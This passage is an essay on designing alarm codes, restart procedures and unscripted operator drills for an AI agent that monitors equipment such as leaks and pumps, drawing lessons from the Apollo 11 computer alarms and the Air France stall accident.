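A model can still send a well-defined code at the wrong time, as the Apollo computer did shortly before the descent. It displayed code 500, which meant that the landing radar's antenna was in the wrong position. The crew saw that the switches were already set correctly, moved them back and forth anyway, and the warning cleared. The software had followed its rule, but it had received a false signal about the antenna.

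A language model can produce a false A2 in more ways. It could copy the code from a maintenance log, repeat it in a loop, or output it because the situation resembles a leak in its training data. Clear definitions do not make these errors rarer, and because leaks are rare, most A2 reports could still be false.

Codes make the agent's errors easier to measure. Engineers can simulate a leak, a stuck sensor and an ordinary busy day, and count how often the agent sends A2, the leak warning, in each. They would need to repeat the test for each new version of the model. With free text, they would first have to decide which phrases count as a leak warning.

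Ordinary software should raise the alarm for conditions it can detect, such as a pressure below a set limit. The agent's codes are useful for conditions that are hard to write as a rule, such as an unusual combination of normal readings, but those codes are also the hardest to check.

A list of codes can also hide unfamiliar faults. If an agent had to choose between A1, A2 and A3, it might report an unknown problem as a leak, and the operator would respond confidently to the wrong thing. The list therefore needs A4 and room for the agent to add a few words. Those words would be as hard to interpret as "HOLD. NOT SAFE.", but the operator would at least know that the agent found no code that fit.

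#### Restarts

Engineers could also borrow the Apollo computer's method of restarting. Its programmers marked points in each essential job from which the computer could safely resume. They tested this by pressing a restart button at random during simulated flights, and Eyles says once the restart system worked, the software carried on every time.

Restarting a looping agent with a clean context is riskier if the old context held the only record that pump 3 is under repair. Ordinary software could store such facts elsewhere and give them to the new copy. It should take them from maintenance records and instruments, not from the agent's conclusions, or the new copy could repeat the error that caused the loop. Engineers could then test the agent by interrupting it at random times in a simulator and checking that it continues safely.

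### Rehearsed responses

The failed simulation before Apollo 11 helped because the controllers made a mistake and then reviewed every alarm. Other rehearsals missed the cause of the overload. Martin writes that in the astronauts' training, the radar switch was not connected to a real computer. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory said some simulators might have revealed the problem if they had accurately reproduced the connection between the radar and the computer. It also noted that some people knew about that connection and others knew what a 15% loss of computing time would do, but the two groups had never discussed it with each other.

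Air France's pilots had also practised stalls, but in conditions unlike those of the accident. They trained at low altitude, expected the warning and had the right response ready. BEA concluded that such exercises could not reproduce the surprise of a real failure, which can prevent a crew from diagnosing the problem or working together.

Operators of an AI agent should therefore practise without knowing what each exercise will involve. Some exercises should have a true code, some a false one, and some a real fault with no code. In others, the agent could print an unfamiliar phrase while the instruments stay normal. Trainers should record what operators did, how long they took, and whether they could explain the code afterwards. Everyone who might see a code should take part, including the technician in the hall, so that nobody is in Aldrin's position.

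The number of faults in training exercises affects what operators learn. Armstrong said that crews were usually "spring-loaded to the abort position" in simulations, which had many failures, but were ready to land in the real flight. Operators who meet a fault in every exercise may shut down too readily at work, while those who rarely practise one may wait too long. Trainers can include many uneventful sessions and tell operators how often the agent's codes have been correct at their site.
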